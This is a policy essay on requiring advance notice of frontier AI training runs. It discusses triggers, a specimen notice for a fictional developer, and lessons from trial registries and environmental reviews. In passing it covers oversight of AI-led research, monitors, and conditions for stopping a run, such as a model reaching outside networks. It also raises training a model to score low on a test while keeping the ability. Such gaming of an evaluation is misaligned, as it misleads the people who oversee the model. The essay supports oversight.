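For a frontier developer, $100 million is not much money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A $100 million threshold can therefore distinguish Anthropic from a university laboratory, but it can't distinguish among Anthropic's own runs. The cost of training a model also falls as chips get cheaper, even if the model is just as dangerous.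 Alder's two stages would cost about $470 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, but only about $235 million at $1.

Spending therefore works better for choosing companies than for choosing runs. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends that governments start with developers, because a frontier system's abilities come from a combination of base models, computing power and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Advance notice still needs a second test for choosing runs, or Alder would have to file a notice for every small experiment.

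Expected capability is the trigger closest to what people are worried about. But the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the line is not easy to draw, and that drawing it too broadly would burden relatively harmless models. ARI wants the regulator to adopt a capability-based definition eventually, with technical help from CAISI. Before training, the trigger would depend on a forecast by the developer, which would have a reason to underestimate capability. Officials could instead use test results from the developer's current model. If that model is already close to a threshold for biological risk, any substantial successor would need a notice. This would miss a new developer whose first large model was dangerous, so it could only supplement a compute threshold.

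The last candidate is planned use of the model for AI research, which could matter a great deal even if the developer never sells the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track this kind of self-improvement and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

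A trigger based on whether a model will help with AI research would cover almost any model a frontier company built. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. A narrower trigger could cover only models expected to *lead* research, meaning that a person sets the goal and checks the result while the AI does most of the work in between. By that standard, AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic concedes that the border between collaborating and leading is subjective.

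None of these triggers is good enough alone, but a fairly short rule could combine them. A developer that spends at least $100 million a year on training would file a notice before:

- any run that it expects to take a model's total training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting every stage
- any further training of such a model that would add more than a quarter to the total in its last notice
- any run above 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer intends the model to lead AI research

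The first test covers Alder's run, and the second covers the weekly updates because their compute adds up. The third would cover the distilled student model only if Alder wanted it to lead research. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so for now the spending test would not exempt any run above that size. It mainly exempts smaller companies that come under the third test.

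The exact thresholds are judgement calls, and ARI is right that a regulator should review them on a fixed schedule. A developer might also split a run to stay below a threshold, which is a problem for whoever checks compliance.

### Belfield's eight items

For the contents of the notice, Belfield's list is a good place to start.

**Dates.** Outside testers can use the dates to plan, and a national cyber agency can use them to see when there will be something to protect. Alder knows its start date exactly and its end date to within a few weeks. Companies may consider both sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate the release date and rush out its own model first.

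**Computing power.** Alder can calculate this from the formula. Officials can use it to see which legal thresholds the run will cross, and anyone can use it to estimate energy use and emissions. Rivals can use it to estimate Alder's costs. If Alder wants to keep the number secret, it will also have to hide its dates or the size of its cluster, because a reader who knows that 100,000 chips will run for about 98 days can multiply the two and come fairly close.

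**Pre-training data.** Belfield suggests disclosing how much biological sequence data the dataset contains, so the virologist would find the genomes here. He also suggests describing precautions against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material for the model to learn from. Alder has chosen its data by this point, though it may later adjust the mix.

Companies guard this information closely because competitors don't know some of their datasets exist, others come from expensive deals with publishers, and a detailed description could help copyright owners sue. But one line giving the kind and quantity of genomes, without a list of websites, would be enough for the virologist to object.

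**Expected capability and risk.** Several companies have their own risk scales, and Belfield would have them say where on the scale they expect the model to fall and whether it will approach a threshold. A company that keeps its Seoul commitments should already have such a prediction, but it is the least certain item on the list. Publishing it is also commercially awkward, because competitors learn how good the next model might be. The most useful part may be whether Alder will take precautions *as if* the model were going to cross the threshold, because Alder can decide that in advance.

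Belfield includes monitoring during the run because scaling laws are inexact and models sometimes surprise their makers. Alder can say which tests it will run on saved copies of the model and how often. Most of this seems safe to publish, although some details might help attackers find weaknesses.

**The cluster.** Knowing where the chips are and who owns them would help a government confirm that nobody is running a secret project on its territory and know whom to call when something goes wrong. Alder has this information. Publishing it might help a saboteur, but Belfield expects the location of frontier runs to become obvious anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training and satellites can see the power plant next door. Alder's cluster would draw only about 150 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, so Alder has a better argument than the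 owner of a one-gigawatt cluster for keeping the address private.

**Security.** Publishing full details of a company's security would be dangerous. Belfield proposes that the company say publicly only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how. The highest level requires much tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, and companies may need government help to reach it. The public statement is worth little unless somebody independent confirms it.

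**Testers** are probably the least sensitive item in the notice, since companies usually name them after training anyway. Belfield mentions uplift studies as one option. These work like randomised trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. They give better evidence than automated tests but cost more and take longer. A reader might reasonably ask whether Alder's two weeks of outside testing leave time for an uplift study on biology.

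### What the list leaves out

Belfield's paper was written when pre-training got most of the attention, and its list includes little about what the model will practise doing. A notice should describe the *training objectives and rewards*. Alder can't list every scoring rule in April, but it can say which kinds of task it plans to use, whether a program, a person or another model will do the scoring, and whether any tasks involve hacking, biology or persuading people. Companies would resist giving more detail, because they compete on these tasks and scoring methods. The broad categories would still be useful to a critic, because a model rewarded for breaking into practice computers, for example, will probably get better at breaking into real ones.

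The notice should also cover *network access during training*. A model learning to do web research could use the live internet or a stored copy of it, and the difference matters a lot if the model starts behaving badly. Alder decides this when it builds the training system, so it can give a definite answer. OpenAI has already disclosed its ban on live internet access.

Another gap is planned internal use. ARI says there is already evidence that models used only inside companies can reach dangerous capability thresholds, and its blueprint treats internal use as deployment. Alder should state in the notice when staff will start using the model and for what. It may not know every use, but it will know whether it plans to give the model access to its research cluster.

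The last addition is the *conditions for stopping*. Belfield asks how a company will watch for trouble, but not what it will do if it finds any. ARI would have developers put the conditions for halting development in their safety frameworks. The conditions for a single run can be more specific, naming the test result or event that stops training, who can order the stop, and what has to happen before training resumes. A company that hasn't settled this beforehand will have to decide in the middle of a very expensive run, when it has a strong incentive to continue. Companies have little commercial reason to keep the conditions secret.

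### Disclosing AI's part in the work

ARI's blueprint models its disclosures about AI's role in research on US rules for listed companies, which file quarterly accounts and promptly report major events in between. Each covered developer would file confidential figures every quarter and report any material shift in automation within four business days of discovering it.

ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and would use estimates such as researcher-hours saved only as a supplement. Companies would also report how much of the AI's work people examine, and whether reviewers have enough time to assess a change and can step in before it takes effect. ARI worries most that automation could make AI advance faster than officials can update their standards, while also reducing human oversight.

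The filings would cover the previous quarter, so Alder could comply fully without mentioning its plans for June. But the measures would work well in a notice, where they would show how much AI contributed to the plan and how much it will do during training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could collect the data by logging every computing job, with the chip-hours it used and a pointer to any AI agent that launched it. They admit that it is hard to define exactly which work advances capabilities, so two companies might still count differently.

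Some of this can clearly be public. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publish information on trends and risks in automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already does this, reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

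The evidence behind such figures is much more sensitive. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So a public notice could give a few headline numbers, but readers should interpret them cautiously.

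### A specimen notice

Alder's full notice might look like this. The details are invented for illustration, except for the size and dates of the run, the virus genomes and the two weeks of outside testing.

| Item | Alder's entry, filed 1 April |
|---|---|
| Model | New general-purpose language model with 10¹² active parameters |
| Dates | Pre-training from 1 June to about 9 August. Reinforcement learning until about 7 September. Cluster available until 30 September in case of delays |
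| Computing power | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, 3.4 × 10²⁶ in total |
| Pre-training data | 40 trillion tokens: 60% web pages, 20% code, 12% books and scientific papers, 7.8% text from our current model, 0.2% virus genomes (80 billion tokens), including viruses that infect people. We scan all sources for signs of poisoning |
| Expected capability and risk | Should complete most software tasks that take a skilled engineer two days. May reach our threshold for helping to make biological weapons, so we will apply the matching safeguards from the start |
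| Monitoring | Weekly tests of a saved copy for biology, hacking and deception |
| Cluster | 100,000 chips at one site in Ohio, which we rent from Larch Compute. About 150 megawatts, from the grid and on-site gas turbines |
| Security | RAND Security Level 3. Two people must approve any copying of the model's parameters |
| Testers | Twelve of our own staff throughout. One outside biosecurity group, with five people and a version without safeguards, from 1 to 14 October |
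| Objectives and rewards | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics, science questions and web research. Programs score about 70% of tasks and another model scores the rest. No tasks in hacking or laboratory biology |
| Network access | None. Web research uses stored pages, and code runs on isolated machines |
| AI's role in development | Our current model leads about 20% of the research for this run, using 10% of our research computing power. People review one in 20 of its code changes |
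| Planned internal use | From 15 October, for coding and for leading AI experiments. A person must approve any experiment above 10,000 chip-hours |
| Conditions for stopping | We pause if the model gives novices substantial help in our biology tests, reaches any outside network, or goes 24 hours without working monitors. The head of safety can order a pause alone. Restarting takes a written decision from the board |
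| Responsible officer | Chief scientist |

This would fit on two pages. The virologist can now see how many genome tokens there are, that outside biology testing lasts two weeks, and that Alder is including the genomes even though it thinks the model might reach its biological threshold. She might ask what the genomes are for, since the notice doesn't give their purpose. A different reader might wonder whether reviewing one in 20 code changes is enough when AI is leading a fifth of the research.

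Some entries, such as the ban on network access, are decisions that Alder can keep to. The capability entry and the end dates are forecasts, and it would be unfair to treat an honest mistake in them as a broken promise.

### When the plan changes

An authority that received an amendment for every adjustment to a training plan would soon stop reading them. The rule should pick out changes that might alter a reader's view of the run's size, its dangers or its safeguards. Alder would have to amend its notice if a change, taken together with all earlier changes since 1 April, did any of the following:

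- raised total computing power more than a quarter above the original figure, which for Alder means above 4.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- moved any category of data by more than ten percentage points
- introduced data or training tasks in a hazardous field, such as pathogens or hacking, that the notice did not mention
- gave the model more network access, or made its internal use earlier or broader
- weakened a commitment on security, monitoring, testing or stopping
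- made Alder expect the model to reach a risk threshold that the notice had ruled out

Measuring from the original filing stops a company from making a large change through a series of small ones.

The deadline should depend on whether Alder chose the change. If Alder decides to add hacking tasks, it can and should file the amendment before adding them. If a weekly test shows unexpected skill at biology, Alder can't file in advance, and ARI's deadline of four business days after discovery seems about right. If a change only makes the run safer, such as cutting off a network connection, Alder should make it at once and file the amendment afterwards.

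Under this rule the K2 Team's 40 rewinds would need no amendments. The team's switch to more web text partway through and Marin's new mathematics data would each need one only if some category had moved by more than ten points. Marin's change of architecture is harder to classify, since anyone using the notice to predict the model's performance would want to know about it. But the change was an engineering repair and added no obvious danger, so it could go in a dated log of smaller changes that the developer files when the run ends.

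## Recording predictions and tests in advance: lessons from clinical trials

In its notice, Alder predicts what its model will be able to do and promises that certain people will test it. Medical researchers have filed dated public plans for about twenty years, so there is decent evidence on how often people follow such plans and what happens when they don't.

### Why medicine needed a registry

In a typical clinical trial, researchers give some patients a treatment, give others a placebo or a different treatment, and compare the results. Until the 2000s, a company that disliked the result could often withhold it. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes two cases. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding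 evidence that a group of painkillers, including Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing what to report after they have seen the data. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures twelve separate outcomes, and the researchers count an outcome as a success if chance alone would produce such a good result 5% of the time. The probability of at least one apparent success is

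1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the researchers report only that outcome, the drug will seem to work, even though every number they publish is true. Real outcomes overlap, so the exact figure would differ.

A dated public entry helps with both problems, because readers can see that the trial exists and which outcome the researchers chose before they had any results.

### The editors' rule and the law

A 1997 American law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials for serious diseases. Many companies ignored it. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, in mid-2004 drug companies had registered only 66% of the trials they were supposed to, compared with 95% for the government's National Institutes of Health.

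In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting after 1 July 2005, and researchers with a trial already under way had until 13 September to register it.

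Submissions of cancer trials rose about tenfold between April and September. Registrations in Japan also peaked around that September. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, cites the editors' announcement as the most important reason. Deborah Zarin, who then ran ClinicalTrials.gov, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had long wanted registries, but the surge in registrations began only after the announcement.

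The editors expected sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to object that registration would cause delay and reveal their plans to competitors. AI companies also worry about revealing their plans to competitors. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that the drug industry resisted at first and then registered in overwhelming numbers. This shows that companies preferred registration to losing access to the journals, but not that registration was a small burden.

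Congress expanded the law in 2007. Besides registering, sponsors of many trials now had to post their results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. But people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and officials didn't publish a rule settling the matter until 2016. Until then, outsiders couldn't reliably measure compliance.

### What goes into an entry

*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists the 20 items that the editors required, which came from a World Health Organization meeting. Many are administrative, such as the funder and a contact person. The most relevant items here describe the treatment and its comparison, who can take part, how many people the researchers plan to enrol, and when they will start. The researchers also name a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment, and say when they will measure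 it, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". They do the same for secondary outcomes.

The editors want all this before the first patient enrols. American law is a little looser and allows 21 days afterwards.

In some early entries, companies wrote "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and the editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the share of industry records with this fault fell from 10% to 2% in those months. But companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 records they added over the same period, and the primary outcomes they did enter varied greatly in how specific they were.

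### Did registration change what trials found?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

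Results from the later trials suggest that registration contributed to the difference between them and the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials might have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

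Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show cause. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, when the registry's website opened, so many of the researchers must have registered partway through. Registering then could still have stopped them from choosing an outcome at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrolled.

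Null results remain common. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials that four leading journals published between 2010 and 2025, and 25 of them found no significant effect on the primary outcome. All 35 came after the editors' rule, so there is no earlier group to compare them with.

Psychologists have a stricter form of registration called a registered report. Reviewers read the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish the study, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

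Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both, but their comparison can't separate the two. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and may choose it when they doubt the hypothesis. Still, for the 96% to be unbiased, nearly all the hypotheses psychologists test would have to be true, and their studies would have to be large enough to detect the effects.

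Registration probably reduces the number of false successes, but neither study gives an effect size that anyone should apply to AI.

### Nobody compares the plan with the paper

A registered plan does little to stop researchers from switching outcomes unless somebody compares it with the published results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, so the discrepancies they found were undisclosed changes.

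The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA*, both members of the group that had made registration compulsory, rejected every letter.

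COMPare covers only five journals and can't show why researchers changed their outcomes, and some may have had good reasons. But an earlier review that the team cites found that, in the studies that checked for this, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team took one to seven hours to check each trial. An editor can look for a registration number in a minute, which is probably why journals enforced the registration requirement so much better than the other part of their policy.

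They didn't enforce even that part perfectly. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals had no registration. Other researchers register late, when they may already know how their trial is going. Researchers registered in advance only 64% of the 1,091 trials that finished at seven California universities between 2014 and 2017, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

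### Four billion dollars in fines that nobody charged

Compliance with the legal duty to post results has been poor. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, covers the whole registry as of September 2019, when 4,209 trials had results due under the new rule. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of these trials and had met the deadline for 40.9%. The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%.

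The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimate that it could have collected over $4 billion by then, but they found no record of any fines. DeVito told The Transmitter, in *Sponsors of clinical trials may report data late or never*, that compliance will only ever be as good as enforcement.

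The FDA has since become a little more active. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it rejected a petition to start imposing fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36% in 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, and the law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency didn't say which period it had examined. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies in October.

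Europe hasn't done much better. A 2018 study found 49.5% compliance there, and Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, puts on-time posting at 48%. Pkhakadze also says the European regulator is introducing new enforcement measures.

Public pressure might fill some of the gap, but the evidence so far is modest. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, contacted 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors' compliance fell.

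### Why the editors did better than the regulator

The editors couldn't fine anyone, but they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, and offered it only to those who had registered. A missed deadline was also hard to correct, because registration had to come before the first patient enrolled. By contrast, a sponsor with overdue results can still post them after a warning, and the FDA says on its page of notices and penalties, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, that it will consider such corrections before deciding on a fine.

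Editors could easily reject a paper, since they didn't need to investigate anyone or win a court case. Because the 11 journals acted together, a rejected author also couldn't just send the paper to a close competitor.

This comparison is a bit unfair to the law, because registering a trial means filling in a form, while reporting results takes more work and may be embarrassing. And since the FDA hardly used its powers, its record shows only that fines do little when nobody expects to pay them, not that enforced fines would fail. The editors also had no hold over a company that was happy never to publish. Their rule could encourage such a company to disclose that a trial existed, but it took a law to make the company post the results.

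### Who could turn Alder away?

AI developers can announce a model on their own websites and start selling it the same day, without needing a journal to publish it. Someone other than journals would therefore have to refuse work whose predictions and tests weren't recorded in advance.

If Congress required approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, the regulator could reject any model whose developer hadn't registered a plan before training. This comes closest to the editors' rule. But officials would find it hard to ban a model that cost Alder about $470 million to train just because its paperwork was late, and Alder would know that. A fixed delay of, say, three months would be easier to impose and would still hurt the developer.

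Large customers such as government departments, banks and hospitals could do something similar without a new law, by agreeing to buy only models that were registered before their training runs. As with the journals, this would work much better if several did it together. It wouldn't affect models that developers kept for their own use.

The company that rents out the chips could act earliest. Larch Compute could refuse to start Alder's run until it saw a registration number. But some developers own their chips and would be checking themselves. Some of the biggest cloud companies also train frontier models, so they would be checking themselves or their competitors.

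Approval at release looks like the best of these options, with the chip owner's check as a backup for models meant for internal use. A developer that used its own chips to train a model for its own staff would avoid both, and might face only the threat of a fine.

### What Alder would register

Alder's specimen notice says the model should complete "most" software tasks that take an engineer two days. Nobody could hold Alder to that, because the notice doesn't say which tasks, how many attempts the model gets or who will judge them. A preregistered training plan would have entries more like these, which are invented:

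| Test | When and by whom | Predicted result (80% range) | What Alder will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a fixed sample of text | Alder, at the end of pre-training | 1.58 to 1.62 | Explain any miss |
| 100 unpublished two-day software tasks, one attempt each | Outside testers, on the finished model | 55 to 80 solved | Publish the result |
| 200 virology troubleshooting questions, on a version without safeguards | Alder weekly, then the outside biosecurity group from 1 to 14 October | 50% to 75% correct | Above 70%, delay staff use until an uplift study is complete |
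| 50 hacking tasks, five attempts each | Alder weekly, then outside testers | 10% to 30% solved | Above 40%, pause training and tell the authority |

An 80% range means that Alder thinks there is an 80% chance of the result falling inside it. Alder could make itself look good by predicting that the model will solve between 0 and 100 of the software tasks, so readers need a way to score the ranges. Statisticians have a simple one, in which lower scores are better:

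score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result missed it

If the model solves 86 tasks, Alder's range of 55 to 80 scores 25 + 60 = 85. A range of 70 to 90 would have scored 20, and 0 to 100 always scores 100. For an 80% range, the factor of ten means that a company gets its best score on average by reporting the range it actually believes. Readers could learn little about Alder's judgement from a single run, but after a few years of entries they could see which companies forecast well.

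Tests for dangerous abilities need extra care because Alder hopes its biology test won't find an effect, whereas a drug company hopes its trial will. A small study is more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices could plan a dangerous experiment unaided and 30% could do it with the model. An uplift study with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take about 62 people in each group. So Alder should register the size of the study, as medical researchers do, and say how large an effect it is meant to detect.

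Alder could also borrow from registered reports by signing an agreement with the biosecurity group before training. The agreement would set the group's access and its 14 days of testing, and would let the group publish its main findings whatever they were, except for details that might help someone build a weapon.

The plan would also need a public log of deviations. In *Comparing dream to reality*, a study of early preregistered psychology papers, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) note that following the plan isn't always feasible or even desirable, but that readers need to know about departures from it. Each entry in Alder's log would give the date, the old and new versions, the reason, and which results Alder had already seen. That last item matters because dropping a test before anyone has run it is much less suspicious than dropping it after a bad score. For example, if Alder found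 that some of the software tasks had leaked into its training data, it could replace the test and report both scores.

### A plan for something that keeps changing

One objection to this comparison is that a clinical trial is designed to answer one question and follows a fixed protocol, while developers adjust training as they go. Marin replaced its model's architecture in the middle of a run, but a medical researcher could hardly change the drug partway through a trial.

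But trials aren't quite that rigid. Researchers may change their outcomes if they disclose the change, and they sometimes stop trials early, as they did with one of the two successful later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample. More importantly, Alder can commit to how it will measure the model and what it will do about the results without registering its whole recipe, so it stays free to change the data mix or the architecture. Marin's registered forecast of its final loss shows that this can work for at least one measure.

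A harder problem is that developers watch the scores during training and respond to them. In many trials, the researchers don't know which patients got the drug until the end. But Alder will see its virology score every week, and could adjust training to keep the score at 69%. If that really makes the model worse at virology, it should satisfy the virologist. But Alder might only have taught the model to do badly on questions of that type, leaving most of the ability intact. The final test therefore needs questions Alder has never seen, and outsiders should run it.

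Fixed tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to list. Medical researchers report unexpected side effects alongside their registered outcomes, and Alder should likewise report unexpected findings and label them as unplanned.

Finally, Alder won't have settled all of its post-training by 1 April. It could register in two parts, filing the first before pre-training and adding the details of its reinforcement learning by 1 August, about a week before that stage begins. The danger thresholds belong in the April filing, because by August Alder will know roughly how good the model is at virology and will be tempted to set the threshold just above that level.

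## Assessing harms before starting: lessons from environmental impact statements

Preregistration would hold Alder to its predictions and tests, but it wouldn't make the company consider a different plan. An environmental impact statement is meant to make government agencies consider other plans. Before an agency decides on a proposed action, it describes the harms it expects and compares the action with alternatives. American agencies have written these statements since 1970 under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

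### From proposal to decision

NEPA covers "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". An action can be federal because an agency carries it out, pays for much of it or has to approve it. How much review it gets depends on the likely harm, as explained in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA. An agency can exclude categories of action that normally do no significant harm, such as routine maintenance. If no exclusion applies and the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it writes a short environmental assessment. It writes a full statement only when it expects significant effects.

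A ski resort shows how the full process works. In the 1980s a company wanted to build on Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State, and needed a permit from the Forest Service. The service studied resorts of several sizes and sent a draft statement to other agencies, local groups and the public. The state's game department replied that development might cut the local deer herd, the state's largest migratory one, by more than half, while the service estimated 15%. The service included both views in the final statement, along with ways to limit the damage, and in July 1984 it approved a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option.

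Four groups challenged the decision in court, and an appeals court ruled for them. It held that the service needed a complete plan for limiting the harm, and a worst-case analysis if it couldn't properly assess the effect on the deer.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It ruled that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the harm but didn't have to adopt them. NEPA would have let it approve the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had studied the effects properly. Other laws might still forbid a harmful choice.

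The Court also explained why agencies no longer had to analyse the worst case. The council had dropped that rule in 1986 after critics pointed out that an author can always make a scenario worse by adding another variable. Under the new rule, an agency that lacked important information had to summarise the credible scientific evidence, including evidence about unlikely but severe harms. This would suit AI better than the old rule, because a developer would have to discuss a possible catastrophe without having to imagine the worst one.

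The statement also gave the county and state time to plan for private development near the resort. They controlled this development, and much of the expected harm would come from it.

### Hundreds of pages and about two years

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from announcement to final statement was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Over the whole period, agencies finished 28% within two years, while 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years. These figures include any time when work stopped, because agencies haven't consistently recorded pauses.

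About 99% of reviews end in an exclusion or a short assessment instead of a full impact statement. Even a short assessment can be slow. Those that the Department of Transportation started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, and that figure leaves out any still unfinished.

The median environmental impact statement was 490 pages long in 2016 and 312 in 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank. Averages are higher because a few statements are very long. The council has reported an average of more than 600 pages without appendices, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity reports an average of more than 1,000.

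In 2023 Congress limited full statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for unusually complex projects. It limited short assessments to one year and 75 pages. Appendices don't count towards the page limits, and agencies can extend the deadlines.

In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what an environmental impact statement has to cover. A federal board had approved a railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, and opponents said the board should also have studied the extra drilling at one end and the refining at the other. The Court ruled 8–0 that the board didn't have to (Buffa, O’Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*). It told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a flaw in the review does not necessarily cancel the approval.

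The council also withdrew its regulations on how all agencies must follow NEPA, saying it probably lacked the authority to issue them. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Pillsbury, a law firm, says each agency's own procedures are now the main rules. Some agencies no longer require a draft for public comment, so outsiders may have less to respond to than they had at Sandy Butte.

### Evidence of better decisions, and of delay

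The time environmental impact statements take is much easier to measure than whether they improve decisions. Agencies may drop their worst ideas before writing anything down, so nobody can count those ideas. There is also no good equivalent of the before-and-after comparison Kaplan and Irvin made for clinical trials.

The R Street Institute found that agencies that spend longer on their documents tend to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. This suggests that careful statements are easier to defend, but a thorough document can still support a bad decision. Agencies also handle different kinds of projects, which could explain some of the difference.

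People also disagree about how much environmental review delays projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that it is rarely the main reason a project is late. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful way to defeat large projects. It adds that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA. Both sides could be partly right. Few projects need a full statement, but those that do can wait years, and agencies that fear lawsuits have a reason to make their reviews too long for anyone to read in full.

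Agencies can avoid a full statement by dividing a project. If a highway department assesses a long road one section at a time, it may find no significant effect from any section. Courts call this segmentation and have tried to prevent it, but guidance the council issued in September 2025 may make it easier. Under that guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", not other projects separate in time or place.

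An agency can also shrink a project or add safeguards until it no longer expects significant harm. This avoids paperwork too, but it may be one of the main ways NEPA does some good, because the revised project should do less damage. It works only if someone checks that the agency kept its promises.

### The bacteria that were supposed to stop frost

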